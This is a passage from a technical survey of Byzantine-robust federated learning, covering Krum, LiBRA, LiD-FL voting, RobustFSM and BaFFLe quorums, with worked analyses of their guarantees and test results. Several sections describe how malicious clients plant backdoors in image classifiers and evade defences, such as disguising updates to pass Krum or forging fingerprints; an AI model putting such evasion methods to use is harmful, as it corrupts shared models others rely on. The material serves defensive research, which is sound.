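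The proof that Krum works assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, which makes them likely to cluster around the true update. When clients' data differ, Krum can lose far more clean accuracy than it did in Karimireddy and colleagues' digit tests. In Kritharakis and colleagues' tests on strongly skewed CIFAR-10 data with no attack, Krum reached about 20% accuracy, compared with about 50% for plain averaging.

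Krum also never checks what an update does, so an attacker can try to place a harmful update where the honest ones cluster. *Bypassing Krum* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) describes a way to do this that needs no access to any honest client's update. The attackers first train several clean models on their own data to estimate where honest updates will lie. They next train a backdoor into a model, then pull its update towards that region while keeping the backdoor working. Finally, they scale the update to the length of an ordinary one.

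In the main test, the server drew 10 of 100 clients per round, including three malicious ones, and trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds. Under Krum, the final model assigned the attacker's chosen label to every triggered image but had 91.8% accuracy on ordinary ones. An older attack, which only limits the size and direction of its updates, reached 76% backdoor success and 71% accuracy. Even with one malicious client per round, the new attack reached 98% success.

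Under the tailored attack, Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of 100 rounds, up from 9. Picking one of the ten updates at random would select a malicious one in about 30 rounds, so Krum was hardly better than chance against this attack. The share of malicious updates that Multi-Krum included in its average rose from 20.7% to 58.3%.

The attack depends on the attackers' data resembling that of honest clients. It still reached 98% success at the strongest skew Subramanian and colleagues tried, although that skew was milder than the strong skew in the FedGreed tests.

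### Comparing outputs instead of parameters

Two updates can be close together as lists of numbers and still produce models that behave differently on some inputs. This suggests comparing what the models compute, as Tijani, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LIBRA*, do. Their method, LiBRA, keeps Krum's score but replaces the distance between updates with a distance between *fingerprints*:

1. Each client takes the same random inputs, ten for each class, and adjusts them until its own trained model gives the strongest possible response for that class.
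2. The client records the model's outputs for all classes on each adjusted input and averages them within each class. With ten classes, this gives a table of 10 × 10 numbers.
3. The server computes Krum's score from the fingerprints and selects clients, then aggregates the selected clients' updates as usual.

The comparison uses a fingerprint of 100 numbers in place of up to 4.9 million parameters, and making the fingerprint requires no clean data. This moves work to the clients, which took 78% to 217% as long to make a fingerprint as to complete a round of local training.

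LiBRA was as robust as the original rules in most tests. Tijani and colleagues used two kinds of backdoor and two kinds of label flipping, with two malicious clients among the ten drawn each round. Krum, Multi-Krum and their LiBRA versions all kept the attack's success rate below 20% in the 11 settings where it worked against plain averaging. When the two distances ranked the same updates, they separated malicious clients from honest ones almost equally well. The LiBRA versions also had higher clean accuracy than the originals, by about 4 points at the median.

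This makes LiBRA a good substitute for comparing parameters, but it isn't yet an answer to *Bypassing Krum*. Tijani and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the fingerprints, and all their clients had data from the same distribution. They point out that in their largest model an attacker could change the parameters in more than four million independent directions with almost no effect on the fingerprint. An easier attack is to submit a false fingerprint, much like a poisoned vote. Each client computes its own fingerprint, so a malicious client could send an honest model's fingerprint along with a backdoored update.

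### When trusted data mislead the server

The LiBRA experiments also suggest a risk in choosing models by loss. In all six settings with a pixel trigger, the most accurate model came from plain averaging or the trimmed mean, and its backdoor worked at least 93% of the time. On CIFAR-10 with the one-pixel trigger, for instance, plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy with a backdoor success rate of 98%, while Krum reached 71.4% accuracy with a success rate of 11%. These models came from separate training runs rather than a single round, but a server choosing among them by accuracy on clean images would pick a backdoored model in all six settings.

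More clean data without the trigger would not help, and neither does FedGreed's guarantee, which a backdoored model can satisfy perfectly.

Trusted data can also be unrepresentative. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the trusted data cover only nine. One candidate is 90% accurate on every class, while another is 92% accurate on the nine and always wrong on the tenth. The server picks the second, although its accuracy across all ten classes is only 82.8%. An attacker who knows which class is missing can make the model misclassify it without lowering the model's score on the trusted data.

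Longer training does not remove this kind of error. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov (2026), in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, analyse a server that weights clients by how well their gradients agree with one computed on trusted data. With the other constants collected into $A$ and $B$, their bound on the average squared gradient of the true loss after $T$ rounds with step size $\gamma$ has the form

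$$\frac{A}{\gamma T} + \frac{2\eta_0}{c} + B\gamma$$

where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks with more rounds and the last with smaller steps. The middle term depends on $\eta_0$, which measures the mismatch between the trusted data and the honest clients' data, and it stays the same however long training runs.

How much mismatch a server can tolerate depends on the task. *FLTrust* (2020), which introduced a similar weighting scheme, reports tests on handwritten digits that varied the share of trusted examples drawn from one class. The error rate under attack was 5% at a share of 10%, and at most 8% at shares of up to 40%. On the shopping records of Mouri and colleagues, a more extreme imbalance did serious damage even without an attack. If an outside auditor held the trusted data, the server would not need to, but *FL-OA* (2026) points out that the auditor's data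 also differ in practice from the data on devices.

A small server dataset seems to be less of a problem than a mismatched one. In the FLTrust tests, 100 images of digits were enough, and larger sets helped only slightly. In tests on clothing images with 40% of clients malicious, Yue and colleagues found that attacks generally did less damage as their initially small evaluation set grew.

But a small set of examples becomes less reliable as the server reuses it. With 100 examples, the measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 90% is typically off by about 3 percentage points. If eight candidates were equally good and their errors independent, the highest-scoring one would look about 4 points better than it is. Real candidates make many of the same mistakes, so the actual effect is smaller, but the server repeats the selection on the same examples every round. Over time, the server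 may favour models that do particularly well on those examples.

Yue and colleagues suspect that overfitting affected one of their tests. Under one attack on CIFAR-10, the hybrid that used evaluation data to choose did worse than the version that used none, though they did not test the cause separately. Kritharakis and colleagues selected models on one half of the test set and measured accuracy on the other. This keeps overfitting in selection from inflating the reported accuracy, but the selection itself can still overfit. A server could use a fresh sample each round if it had enough trusted data. The clients together have far more data, but to use it for scoring, the server has to rely on what they report.

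## Keeping a list of models and letting clients vote

LiD-FL (Liu et al., AAAI 2025) scores candidate models on the clients' data but limits each client's report to a single vote. The server keeps several global models and never has to decide which is right. The method needs no trusted data, and it can work when most clients are malicious, as long as the server knows a lower bound on the share γ of clients that are honest.

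### One round of LiD-FL

The server holds a list of $q$ models. Each round has five steps:

1. The server draws one model from the list and one client, both at random, and sends the model to the client.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns an update. A malicious client can return anything.
3. The server adds the update to the model it drew. The result joins the list as a new candidate and the original stays, so there are now $q + 1$ candidates.
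4. The server sends all the candidates to all the clients. Each honest client computes their losses on data that it has kept out of training, and votes for the candidate with the lowest loss. Malicious clients vote as they please.
5. The server drops the candidate with the fewest votes.

The server drops only the candidate with the fewest votes, so a good model just has to avoid coming last. Suppose the server keeps two models, 14 of 35 clients are honest, and all 14 vote for the best of the three candidates. The 21 malicious clients could easily make another candidate win. But to push the best one into last place, they would have to give each of the other two at least 15 votes, for a total of 30, and they have only 21.

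### How long the list has to be

Returning several answers when a single answer would be unsafe is called *list-decodable learning*. The name comes from coding theory, where a decoder that can't recover a badly damaged message may return a short list of possible messages. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, call a problem list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output a list of limited length with at least one answer within a set error.

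The symmetry argument that rules out a single answer at an honest share of one half also gives a minimum list length for smaller shares. If 20% of clients are honest, the attacker can divide the rest into four groups of 20% each, with each group behaving as honest clients would if a different answer were right. The server then has five equal groups supporting five different answers and no way to identify the honest group, so its list must include all five answers to be certain of containing the right one. For an honest share γ, the minimum length is $\lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$, which is 1/γ rounded down.

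LiD-FL's voting step needs a list of the same length. With $m$ clients and $q + 1$ candidates, the average candidate gets $m/(q+1)$ votes, and the candidate in last place can't have more than that. If all $\gamma m$ honest clients vote for the same model, it is therefore safe when

$$\gamma m > \frac{m}{q+1}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q + 1 > \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is $q = \lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$. With 40% of clients honest, the server needs two models, and with 20% it needs five. With a clear honest majority it needs only one, and LiD-FL becomes a vote between the current model and the new one.

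If the honest clients disagree, at least one model that an honest client voted for still survives, because the server drops only one candidate per round. This guarantee is weak, since that client may have misjudged the model.

The algorithms of Charikar and colleagues find good candidates by working with all the data at once. They rely on the fact that false data resembling the real data can bias the answer only a little, while false data that look very different form a separate cluster. LiD-FL instead finds good candidates without clustering, by drawing one client at a time, and each client drawn is honest with probability γ.

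### How many honest mistakes the vote can absorb

Honest clients judge the candidates on limited data, so some of them will vote for the wrong one. In the example with 35 clients, 14 of them honest, and a list of two, the best of the three candidates is sure to keep its place on the list if it gets 12 votes, because the other two share the remaining 23 and one of them has at most 11. If it gets only 11 votes, it can lose its place, because the other two share 24 and may have 12 each. The best candidate therefore keeps its place if two honest clients vote for the wrong model, but can lose it if three do.

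Liu and colleagues ran their tests with 35 clients and the shortest permissible list. The same count for each of their settings gives:

| Malicious clients | Honest clients | List size | Votes that make the best candidate safe | Honest mistakes it can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| 21 | 14 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 28 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

To exploit a third mistake in the middle row, the malicious clients have to split their votes carefully. Suppose 11 honest clients vote for the best candidate and three for the second best. The 21 malicious clients must give nine votes to the second best and 12 to the worst, so that both end up with 12 and the best comes last with 11. If all 21 vote for the worst, the second best comes last with three votes and the best stays.

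A longer list lets the vote tolerate more mistakes by honest clients. With 14 honest clients and a list of four, eight votes guarantee that the best candidate stays on the list, so six honest clients can vote wrongly. However, when the server picks one model from the list to train, it picks the best one less often if the list is longer.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that the best model on the list improves over time, under several assumptions:

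- The loss is *strongly convex*, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount $\alpha$ and so has a single lowest point. It is also *smooth*, meaning that its curvature never exceeds $\beta$.
- The honest clients' data come from the same distribution, and the random noise in their gradients has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$.
- Each client can estimate any model's loss to within $\eta$ with probability at least $p$, independently of the other clients.

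For simplicity, the proof also gives every client the same amount of data and has it take a single training step. Let $\Delta_0$ be the expected gap between the starting model's true loss and the lowest possible loss, and let $\Delta_T$ be the same gap for the best model on the list after $T$ rounds. If there are enough clients and $q \ge \lfloor 1/\gamma \rfloor$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta T$

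$$\Delta_T \le \Delta_0 \exp\left(-(1-\delta)\,\frac{\gamma}{q}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,T\right) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\delta$ is the chance that the vote in a given round removes a candidate that is better than all the others by at least $2\eta$.

The exponent contains $\gamma/q$ because a round is certain to be useful only if the server draws both the best model, which has probability $1/q$, and an honest client, which has probability $\gamma$. With 40% of clients honest and a list of two models, this happens in one round out of five, so the guaranteed progress is five times slower than if honest clients trained the best model every round. With 20% honest and a list of five, it is 25 times slower.

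The last term, $\varepsilon$, doesn't shrink with longer training. Apart from a factor very close to 1, it equals

$$\varepsilon = \frac{q\,(4\eta\beta + \sigma^2)}{2\alpha\gamma}.$$

The $\eta$ term allows slow poisoning. A malicious client can return a model only slightly worse than the one it received. If the difference is less than $2\eta$, twice the error in a single estimate, honest clients may not notice it, and malicious voters can help remove the better version. The list can lose up to $2\eta$ this way each round, though useful rounds recover some of the loss. If the largest curvature is ten times the smallest, $\gamma$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 2, the accumulated loss can reach $100\eta$.

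### How accurate the voters must be

For an honest client to be sure of recognising a clearly better candidate, all $q + 1$ of its loss estimates must be accurate, which the proof gives a probability of $p^{q+1}$. On average, the honest clients must supply more than $m/(q+1)$ correct votes, so

$$p^{q+1} > \frac{1}{(q+1)\gamma}.$$

With γ = 0.4 and $q = 2$, the right-hand side is 0.833, so each estimate must be accurate with probability above about 0.94. With $q = 4$, the right-hand side falls to 0.5 and the required probability to about 0.87. Making the list longer than that barely helps. The required probability is lowest at $q = 6$, at about 0.863, and then rises because each client has more estimates to get right.

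The multiplication treats one client's estimates as independent, although the client makes them all on the same examples. A version that allows for any dependence requires slightly more, 0.944 at $q = 2$ and 0.90 at $q = 4$.

These probabilities refer to a chosen precision $\eta$, and high precision requires a lot of data. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues show that if losses lie between 0 and $H$, a client can meet the requirement with $2H^2\ln(2/(1-p))/\eta^2$ validation examples. For $p = 0.95$ and $\eta = H/10$, that is 738 examples, while the average client in their handwriting tests had about 200. The formula is conservative, and comparing two models on the same examples is easier than measuring either loss exactly, but many clients will still miss small differences between candidates.

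### A missing square and a long training run

The theorem also states how many clients are enough, and that number is too low because of a slip in the proof. Let $g = p^{q+1} - 1/((q+1)\gamma)$ be the margin by which the accuracy condition holds, and let $k$ be the number of honest clients. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent votes strays from its average, bounds the chance of a failed vote:

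$$\delta \le e^{-2kg^2}.$$

In the next line of the proof, Liu and colleagues replace $g^2$ with $g$. Since $g$ is less than 1, its square is smaller, and the true bound is weaker than the one they use. The missing square carries over into the theorem:

$$\text{stated: } m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma g} \qquad\qquad \text{with the square: } m \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\gamma g^2}$$

The difference is large when the margin is small. For example, if γ = 0.4, $q = 2$ and $p = 0.99$, then $g = 0.137$. To keep the risk of any failed vote in 1,500 rounds to at most 5%, the server needs 95 clients according to the stated formula, but 687 according to the corrected one.

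Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, so the true requirement is lower than the number it gives, but it is still more than 95 clients. With 95 clients, 38 of them honest, the best candidate is in danger if it gets 31 votes or fewer. If each honest client votes correctly with probability $p^3$, the candidate gets that few votes about once in 8,700 rounds. Over 1,500 rounds, the chance that this happens at least once is about 16%, more than three times the intended risk.

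The factor $T$ appears in $1 - \delta T$ because a single failed vote can remove the only good model, so the guarantee requires every vote to succeed. Longer training brings the model closer to the ideal but gives the attackers more opportunities, and once $T$ reaches $1/\delta$ the theorem guarantees nothing. To keep the same overall risk over ten times as many rounds, the server needs a $\delta$ ten times smaller. This is easy to achieve with many clients, since $\delta$ shrinks exponentially as their number grows.

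With only 35 clients, the bound gives no guarantee over 1,500 rounds. If 14 honest clients each vote correctly with probability $0.99^3$, at least three of them make a mistake in about 0.75% of rounds, or roughly 11 of the 1,500. In those rounds, attackers who divided their votes perfectly could remove the best model. The damage would depend on how good the remaining candidates were.

### Tests with handwriting and photographs

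In experiments, LiD-FL did far better than this worst case. Liu and colleagues tested it on 5% of the 805,263 images in FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, and on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. They distributed the images among the clients at random, so that all clients had the same kind of data. They trained a small convolutional network, a type of neural network common in image recognition, on both datasets. They also trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on FEMNIST.

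The malicious clients used six attacks on training:

- *Label flipping*: train on data with the labels reversed.
- *Sign flipping*: reverse the direction of an honest update.
- *Gauss*: send random noise of the same scale as an honest update.
- *Empire*: send a negative multiple of the average honest update.
- *Omniscient*: send whatever would give a plain average the value that the attacker wants.
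- *LIE* (from *A Little Is Enough*): shift the average honest update by an amount small enough to hide among the differences between honest clients.

They also used the Worst voting attack unless stated otherwise. For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates), and an average that first shrinks overly long updates.

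The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For LiD-FL it shows the range over all six attacks. The last two columns show the highest accuracy among the four other methods, which overstates how well any one of them did overall, since no single method was best throughout.

| Task | Malicious clients | LiD-FL | Others, Gauss attack | Others, remaining five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, logistic regression | 40% | 57–58 | 63 | 58 |
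| Handwriting, logistic regression | 60% | 55–57 | 62 | 44 |
| Handwriting, logistic regression | 80% | 49–55 | 57 | 15 |
| Handwriting, convolutional network | 40% | 74–76 | 80 | 71 |
| Handwriting, convolutional network | 60% | 71–73 | 78 | 33 |
| Photographs, convolutional network | 60% | 50–53 | 63 | 25 |

LiD-FL's accuracy hardly depends on the attack and falls only slowly as the malicious share grows. The other methods collapse under most attacks once malicious clients are in the majority, as expected, since they all need an honest majority. The rows for 40% malicious clients are a fairer comparison, and LiD-FL still has by far the best worst-case accuracy there. With the convolutional network, every other method fell to 5% or less under at least one attack, while LiD-FL never fell below 74%.

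Under the Gauss attack, LiD-FL was less accurate than the best other method in every row. Random noise from many clients largely cancels out in an average, so averaging can still use the honest updates. LiD-FL trains with only one client per round, so it makes no progress in a round if that client is malicious.

The table omits the convolutional network's results at 80% because they look unreliable. Of the 30 entries that Liu and colleagues report for that setting, 26 are identical to those at 60%, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. The logistic regression results at 80% show no such repetition.

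Some features of the tests favoured LiD-FL. Liu and colleagues chose the training settings that worked best for LiD-FL without an attack. The attacks were also designed mostly for servers that combine many updates. Empire, for instance, scales a reversed update so that the average of all updates points slightly backwards. LiD-FL takes no average, so against it Empire amounts to an ordinary reversed update. None of the attackers tried slow poisoning with matching votes, and none tried to insert a backdoor, although honest voters might have preferred a backdoored model.

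The tests also used conditions the theorem doesn't cover, since a convolutional network's loss isn't convex and clients trained for 20 or 25 steps at a time instead of one. The good results are therefore evidence for the method but don't confirm the proof.

### Two ways to cast false votes

Liu and colleagues compared two voting attacks on the handwriting data with 60% of clients malicious. Malicious clients vote for the candidate with the highest loss in the Worst voting attack, and for a random candidate other than the best in the Random voting attack. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

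| Model | Votes | Empire | Gauss | Label flip | LIE | Omniscient | Sign flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Worst | 57 | 55 | 56 | 57 | 57 | 56 |
| Logistic regression | Random | 56 | 56 | 56 | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Convolutional network | Worst | 72 | 71 | 72 | 72 | 73 | 73 |
| Convolutional network | Random | 73 | 69 | 73 | **60** | 73 | 75 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the Random attack is usually less effective. They explain that random votes sometimes keep a new model that is not yet the best but isn't poisoned, and later rounds can then improve it. For example, suppose the candidates are a good model, a decent new one and a ruined one. Under the Worst attack, the good model gets 14 votes, the ruined one gets 21 and the decent one gets none, so the server drops the decent one. Under the Random attack, the decent and ruined models get about ten votes each,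 and the server may drop either one.

The evidence for this order is weak, though. Accuracy is higher under Random votes in six of the 12 comparisons, equal in three and lower in three. Most differences are one or two points, while results from repeated runs typically varied by three to five.

The one big difference goes the other way, with accuracy at 72% under Worst votes and only 60% under Random votes when the convolutional network faces the LIE attack. Liu and colleagues don't explain this, but LIE is the attack most likely to divide honest voters, because its changes are small. Suppose there are three candidates, and eight honest clients vote for the best one, six for a slightly poisoned copy, and none for a ruined model. Under the Worst attack, all 21 malicious votes go to the ruined model, and the server drops the copy, which has the fewest votes. Under the Random attack, the malicious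 clients split their votes at random between the copy and the ruined model. About 81% of the time, both end up with more than eight votes, and the server drops the best candidate.

The 60% is also an average over five runs, and one of them may have failed completely. Four runs at 74% and one at 5% would give this average. Two other LIE results fit the same pattern. One of them, from a variant of LiD-FL, has an average of 63% and a standard deviation of 29 points, which four runs at about 77% and one at 5% would produce. If this reading is right, LiD-FL usually withstands LIE completely but occasionally loses its good model permanently, which is the kind of failure that $\delta T$ counts.

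Neither voting attack is the most harmful one possible. Attackers who know the rule would estimate the honest votes and divide their own so that the best candidate comes last. The Worst attack instead puts all its votes on one candidate. This still guarantees that candidate a place on the list, so with $q = 2$ the server wastes about half of its rounds on a bad model.

### Longer lists and averaged updates

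In an appendix, Liu and colleagues varied the list size from two to five on the handwriting data, with 60% of clients malicious. Average accuracy stayed between 55% and 58% for the logistic regression and between 72% and 75% for the convolutional network. Accuracy varied less between runs when the list was longer. For the convolutional network under label flipping and Worst votes, the standard deviation fell from 4 points with two models to less than half a point with five.

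This fits the vote count, since longer lists tolerate more mistakes by honest clients. Longer lists did not lower the final accuracy, even though the theorem gives them a slower rate, perhaps because a longer list often holds several good models and training any of them is useful. The appendix reports tests only on label flipping and sign flipping, so it doesn't show whether a longer list would have prevented the failure under LIE.

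A second experiment had all the clients train in each round. The server then groups their updates, averages each group and picks one of the averages at random as the new update. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of forming groups, both of which require the number of honest clients, $k$:

- *Random nearest neighbours* picks a random update, groups it with the updates closest to it to make a group of $k$, removes the group and repeats until no updates are left.
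- *Minimum enclosing ball* looks for the tightest group of $k$ updates first, removes it and repeats.

With 35 clients and $k = 14$, each method makes two groups of 14 and one of seven. Ideally, one group consists mostly of honest clients, whose averaged updates are less noisy than a single update.

Random nearest neighbours improved nearly every result. For the convolutional network, it raised accuracy from about 72% to 77% under most attacks, and the lowest result over the six attacks rose from 71% to 74%. The other method, which looks for the tightest group of updates, also reached 77% under three attacks but fell to 70% under Omniscient and 63% under LIE. Looking for the tightest group is risky because colluding clients can send almost identical updates, but Liu and colleagues do not identify the cause of these drops. Both methods require every client to train in every round, which LiD-FL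 otherwise avoids.

### Choosing from the finished list

These accuracies are for the best model on the final list. After training, every client tested every model on its own test data, and Liu and colleagues reported the highest average accuracy of any model. A real server can't do this safely, because malicious clients could lie about their results. Liu and colleagues therefore let each client test the listed models on its own data and use one it finds acceptable.

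An honest client can often pick a good model from the list easily. Charikar and colleagues show that the number of verified examples needed to pick a good answer from a list grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. An honest client can use its own data as verified examples if they resemble everyone else's. If the list has two models, and the Worst attack has kept one of them there because it is so bad, a few dozen images should be enough. The choice is harder for a client with little or unusual data, and a backdoored model may pass the client's test.

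A longer list can contain a more accurate answer. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, study the problem of finding the centre of a bell-shaped cloud of points when most of the data are false. With an honest share γ, they show that a list containing an answer within distance $\varepsilon$ of the true centre needs a length of about

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log^2(1/\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

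up to a constant factor in the exponent. The length doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is good news for large models. But halving the error multiplies the exponent by four, so a list of 10 would grow to about 10,000. Trusted data could still pick from such a list, since the logarithm of 10,000 is small. LiD-FL, on the other hand, would have to send 10,000 models to every client in every round. In LiD-FL, collecting more data per client is a more practical way to improve accuracy, because it reduces both the noise in updates and the number of wrong votes.

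A server with trusted data can also avoid keeping a list. In *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues combine a small clean dataset with the clients' gradients to produce a single model. The server first removes gradients that are probably false, then looks for the directions in which the remaining ones disagree strongly. In those directions it uses the gradient from its clean data, and in all others it uses the clients' average. For example, if half the clients send (+1, 3) and the other half send (−1, 3), the server takes the first number from its own data and the second from the clients.

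This method works whatever share of the clients is malicious, and it uses the clean data only where the clients don't determine the answer. Liu, Huang and colleagues report that it needs fewer clean examples than making a list and then choosing from it. But their guarantee requires the number of clients to grow in proportion to the number of parameters divided by the honest share. A model with 100,000 parameters and 40% honest clients would need about 250,000 clients. They also assume that the attacker doesn't know the clean data.

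### Letting each client choose for itself

If clients choose a model for themselves at the end of training, they could also do so in every round, and the server would have no votes to count. *RobustFSM* (Tran, Truong and Le, 2025) uses this idea for a related task, in which clients jointly pick a few items that best represent the large collection they hold between them, such as ten photographs out of 500. Each client scores a selection by how well it covers the client's own data. Each added item helps less as the selection grows, a property called *submodularity*.

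In each round, clients send the server their suggested changes to the selected model. The server forms two overlapping groups, each containing two thirds of the clients. It chooses one group so that the suggestions in it are as similar as possible, and the other so that they are as different as possible. The server averages the suggestions within each group to get two candidates and sends both to the clients. Each client continues from the candidate that scores better on its own data.

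The group of similar clients is safer when malicious clients send random suggestions, because random suggestions are scattered and the honest clients are the ones that resemble each other. But if the malicious clients all promote the same bad items, which Tran and colleagues call the *Include* attack, they are the similar ones, and the varied group is safer. The server doesn't know which attack it faces, but an honest client can see which candidate works better.

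Tran and colleagues tested this with 60 clients whose data differed. They scored results on a scale where 0% is a random selection and 100% is the result of ordinary averaging without an attack. When a third of the clients were malicious and used the Include attack, RobustFSM scored 96% on CIFAR-10 photographs and ordinary averaging scored 80%. On a set of medical images, RobustFSM scored 85% and ordinary averaging scored 40%.

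The server needed both candidates. On the medical images, a server that used only the similar group did worse than ordinary averaging under the Include attack, and one that used only the varied group did worse under random suggestions.

Because each client chooses only for itself, malicious clients can't outvote honest ones, and clients with different data don't have to agree on one candidate. But malicious clients can still corrupt both candidates through their suggestions. RobustFSM assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but they can still be a majority in one group. If 49% of all clients are malicious and all of them end up in the same group, they make up almost three quarters of it. RobustFSM selects items rather than training a model, so its results don't show how well the same choice would work between two neural networks.

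## Setting quorums and filtering dishonest votes

LiD-FL only has to drop the candidate with the fewest votes, but a server that keeps a single global model must decide each round whether to accept the new model or keep the old one. If clients vote on this, the server needs to set how many rejections are enough to discard the new model. Malicious clients can block every new model if this number is too low, or get a poisoned one accepted if it is too high. Marson and colleagues call this number the *quorum*. In their scheme, BaFFLe, the right quorum depends on how many voters may be malicious and how often honest ones make mistakes.

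### How a BaFFLe validator decides

One round of BaFFLe has five steps:

1. The server averages the clients' updates into a new global model. It then draws ten clients at random as validators and sends them this model and the 21 most recently accepted ones.
2. Each validator runs all the models on its own data and computes two error rates for each class. One counts images of that class that the model labels as something else, and the other counts images of other classes that the model wrongly puts in that class. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per model.
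3. The validator computes how these numbers changed from each model to the next.
4. It measures how far the latest change lies from its nearest neighbours among the earlier changes, compared with how far those neighbours lie from one another. If the result is above the recent average, it votes to reject.
5. If the rejections reach the quorum, the server discards the new model and goes back to the old one.

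Because validators look at how a model's performance differs from that of recent models, an honest client with unusual data doesn't reject a model merely for failing on rare images that every recent model also failed on. This reduces honest mistakes, but it doesn't help the server identify dishonest validators, since it receives only a yes or no from each one.

The validators see only the combined model, so the server can use *secure aggregation*, a protocol that reveals the sum of the updates but no single client's update. But each rejection also discards the honest clients' work. If ten clients train in each round and 10% of a large population is malicious, only 35% of rounds have no malicious trainer, and this falls to 11% if 20% of the population is malicious. An attacker who poisoned every round they could would slow training badly even if the validators caught every poisoned model.

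### Deriving the quorum

Suppose there are $n$ validators, $f$ of them malicious, and every honest validator judges correctly. The quorum $q$ must be larger than $f$, or the malicious validators could reject a clean model by themselves. It must also be no larger than the number of honest validators, or they couldn't reject a poisoned model without help:

$$f < q \le n - f$$

With ten validators and three malicious ones, any quorum from 4 to 7 works. With five malicious ones, none does.

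In practice, the server draws the validators at random, so $f$ varies from round to round. If 30% of a very large population is malicious, the chance that a draw of ten validators gives the attackers control depends on the quorum as follows.

| Quorum | Attackers can reject a clean model | Attackers can save a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 1% |
| 5 | 15% | 5% |
| 6 | 5% | 15% |
| 7 | 1% | 35% |

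A low quorum makes sense if a backdoor would be much worse than a lost round. Protecting against both requires more validators.

Marson and colleagues suggest that the server could accept the model by default unless enough validators reject it. Validators who don't answer then count as approving the model, which helps the attacker if honest devices are often offline.

### When honest validators make mistakes

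Now suppose only $a$ of the honest validators notice a poisoned model, and $c$ of them wrongly reject a clean one. The condition becomes

$$f + c < q \le a.$$

Suppose there are seven honest validators and three malicious ones, and five of the honest validators detect a poisoned model. The quorum for rejecting a model can be 4 or 5 if no honest validator rejects clean models, but must be exactly 5 if one does. If only four detect the poisoning and one honest validator rejects clean models, no quorum works.

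If honest validators make both kinds of mistake equally often, the condition reduces to $a > n/2$, so more than half of all validators must be honest and judge correctly. With ten validators, three of them malicious, at least six of the seven honest ones must judge correctly.

Marson and colleagues estimated the number of mistakes from their test with an attacker who knew about the defence. Most of the poisoned models in that test drew at least five rejections from ten validators, so they took one half as the worst case. They then required the honest validators who notice to outnumber the malicious ones. For ten validators, this gives

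$$f < 0.5\,(10 - f), \quad\text{or}\quad f < 3.33,$$

which seems to allow three malicious validators. But half of seven is 3.5, and there is no whole number above 3 and no larger than 3.5 to use as the quorum. The safe number is two. Four of the eight honest validators then notice the poisoning, and a quorum of 4 leaves room for one false alarm.

### Detection rates and false alarms

Marson and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 photographs with 100 clients and on FEMNIST handwriting with 3,550. A single malicious client tried to replace the global model with a backdoored one. The table gives the results when only clients voted, with a quorum of 5, for three ways of dividing the data between clients and server.

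| Earlier changes compared | Photographs: missed | Photographs: false alarms | Handwriting: missed | Handwriting: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–10% | 1–2% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2–3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–2% | 0–10% | 0% |

With a history of 20 earlier changes, BaFFLe caught every poisoned model. But the choice of 20 matters a lot, and Marson and colleagues made it after seeing these results. The handwriting attack was also easy to spot once the history was long enough, because it relabelled a whole class. Any quorum from 3 to 9 worked on handwriting, while the best range on photographs was 5 to 7.

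Voting greatly reduced false alarms. In tests on photographs, a server checking alone rejected 11% to 19% of clean models, while the ten clients voting together rejected 2% to 3%. A drop of roughly this size is expected if validators make errors independently. If each of ten validators wrongly rejects a clean model 15% of the time, five or more do so together only about 1% of the time.

Marson and colleagues describe no test in which validators lie, and dishonest votes would remove much of this margin. If three of the ten validators always reject, two false alarms among the seven honest ones are enough to reach a quorum of 5. With a 15% false-alarm rate for each honest validator, that happens in 28% of rounds. Raising the quorum to 7 reduces this to about 1%, but then all seven honest validators must notice a poisoned model if the three dishonest ones vote to accept it.

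The results of the test with an informed attacker warrant the same caution. When clients and server voted together, they missed none of the poisoned models. But if three validators had voted to accept and each of the other seven had an even chance of noticing the poisoning, at least five would have voted to reject only 23% of the time. The miss rates are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each was measured on very few poisoned models.

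*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022) reports a much worse result for BaFFLe. Under an attack that trains the backdoor while keeping the model's other behaviour close to normal, the backdoor worked 80% of the time. However, that test started at round 100, with 30 clean rounds as a history. Marson and colleagues switched BaFFLe on only after 500 rounds, since early models change so much that large changes are weak evidence of poisoning. In their test from that point on, BaFFLe missed only one poisoned model. Backdoors from earlier rounds did little lasting harm because further training soon removed them from the immature model.

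### Rolling back when reported losses rise

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (FPP) also compares the new model with an old one, but its clients report losses instead of voting. In the main tests, the server asked nine of 12 clients for the new model's loss on their own data and averaged the losses. If the average was more than 1.25 times the last approved model's, the server restored that model. Otherwise, the new model became the approved one. The six clients with the highest losses then trained, because they had the most room for improvement.

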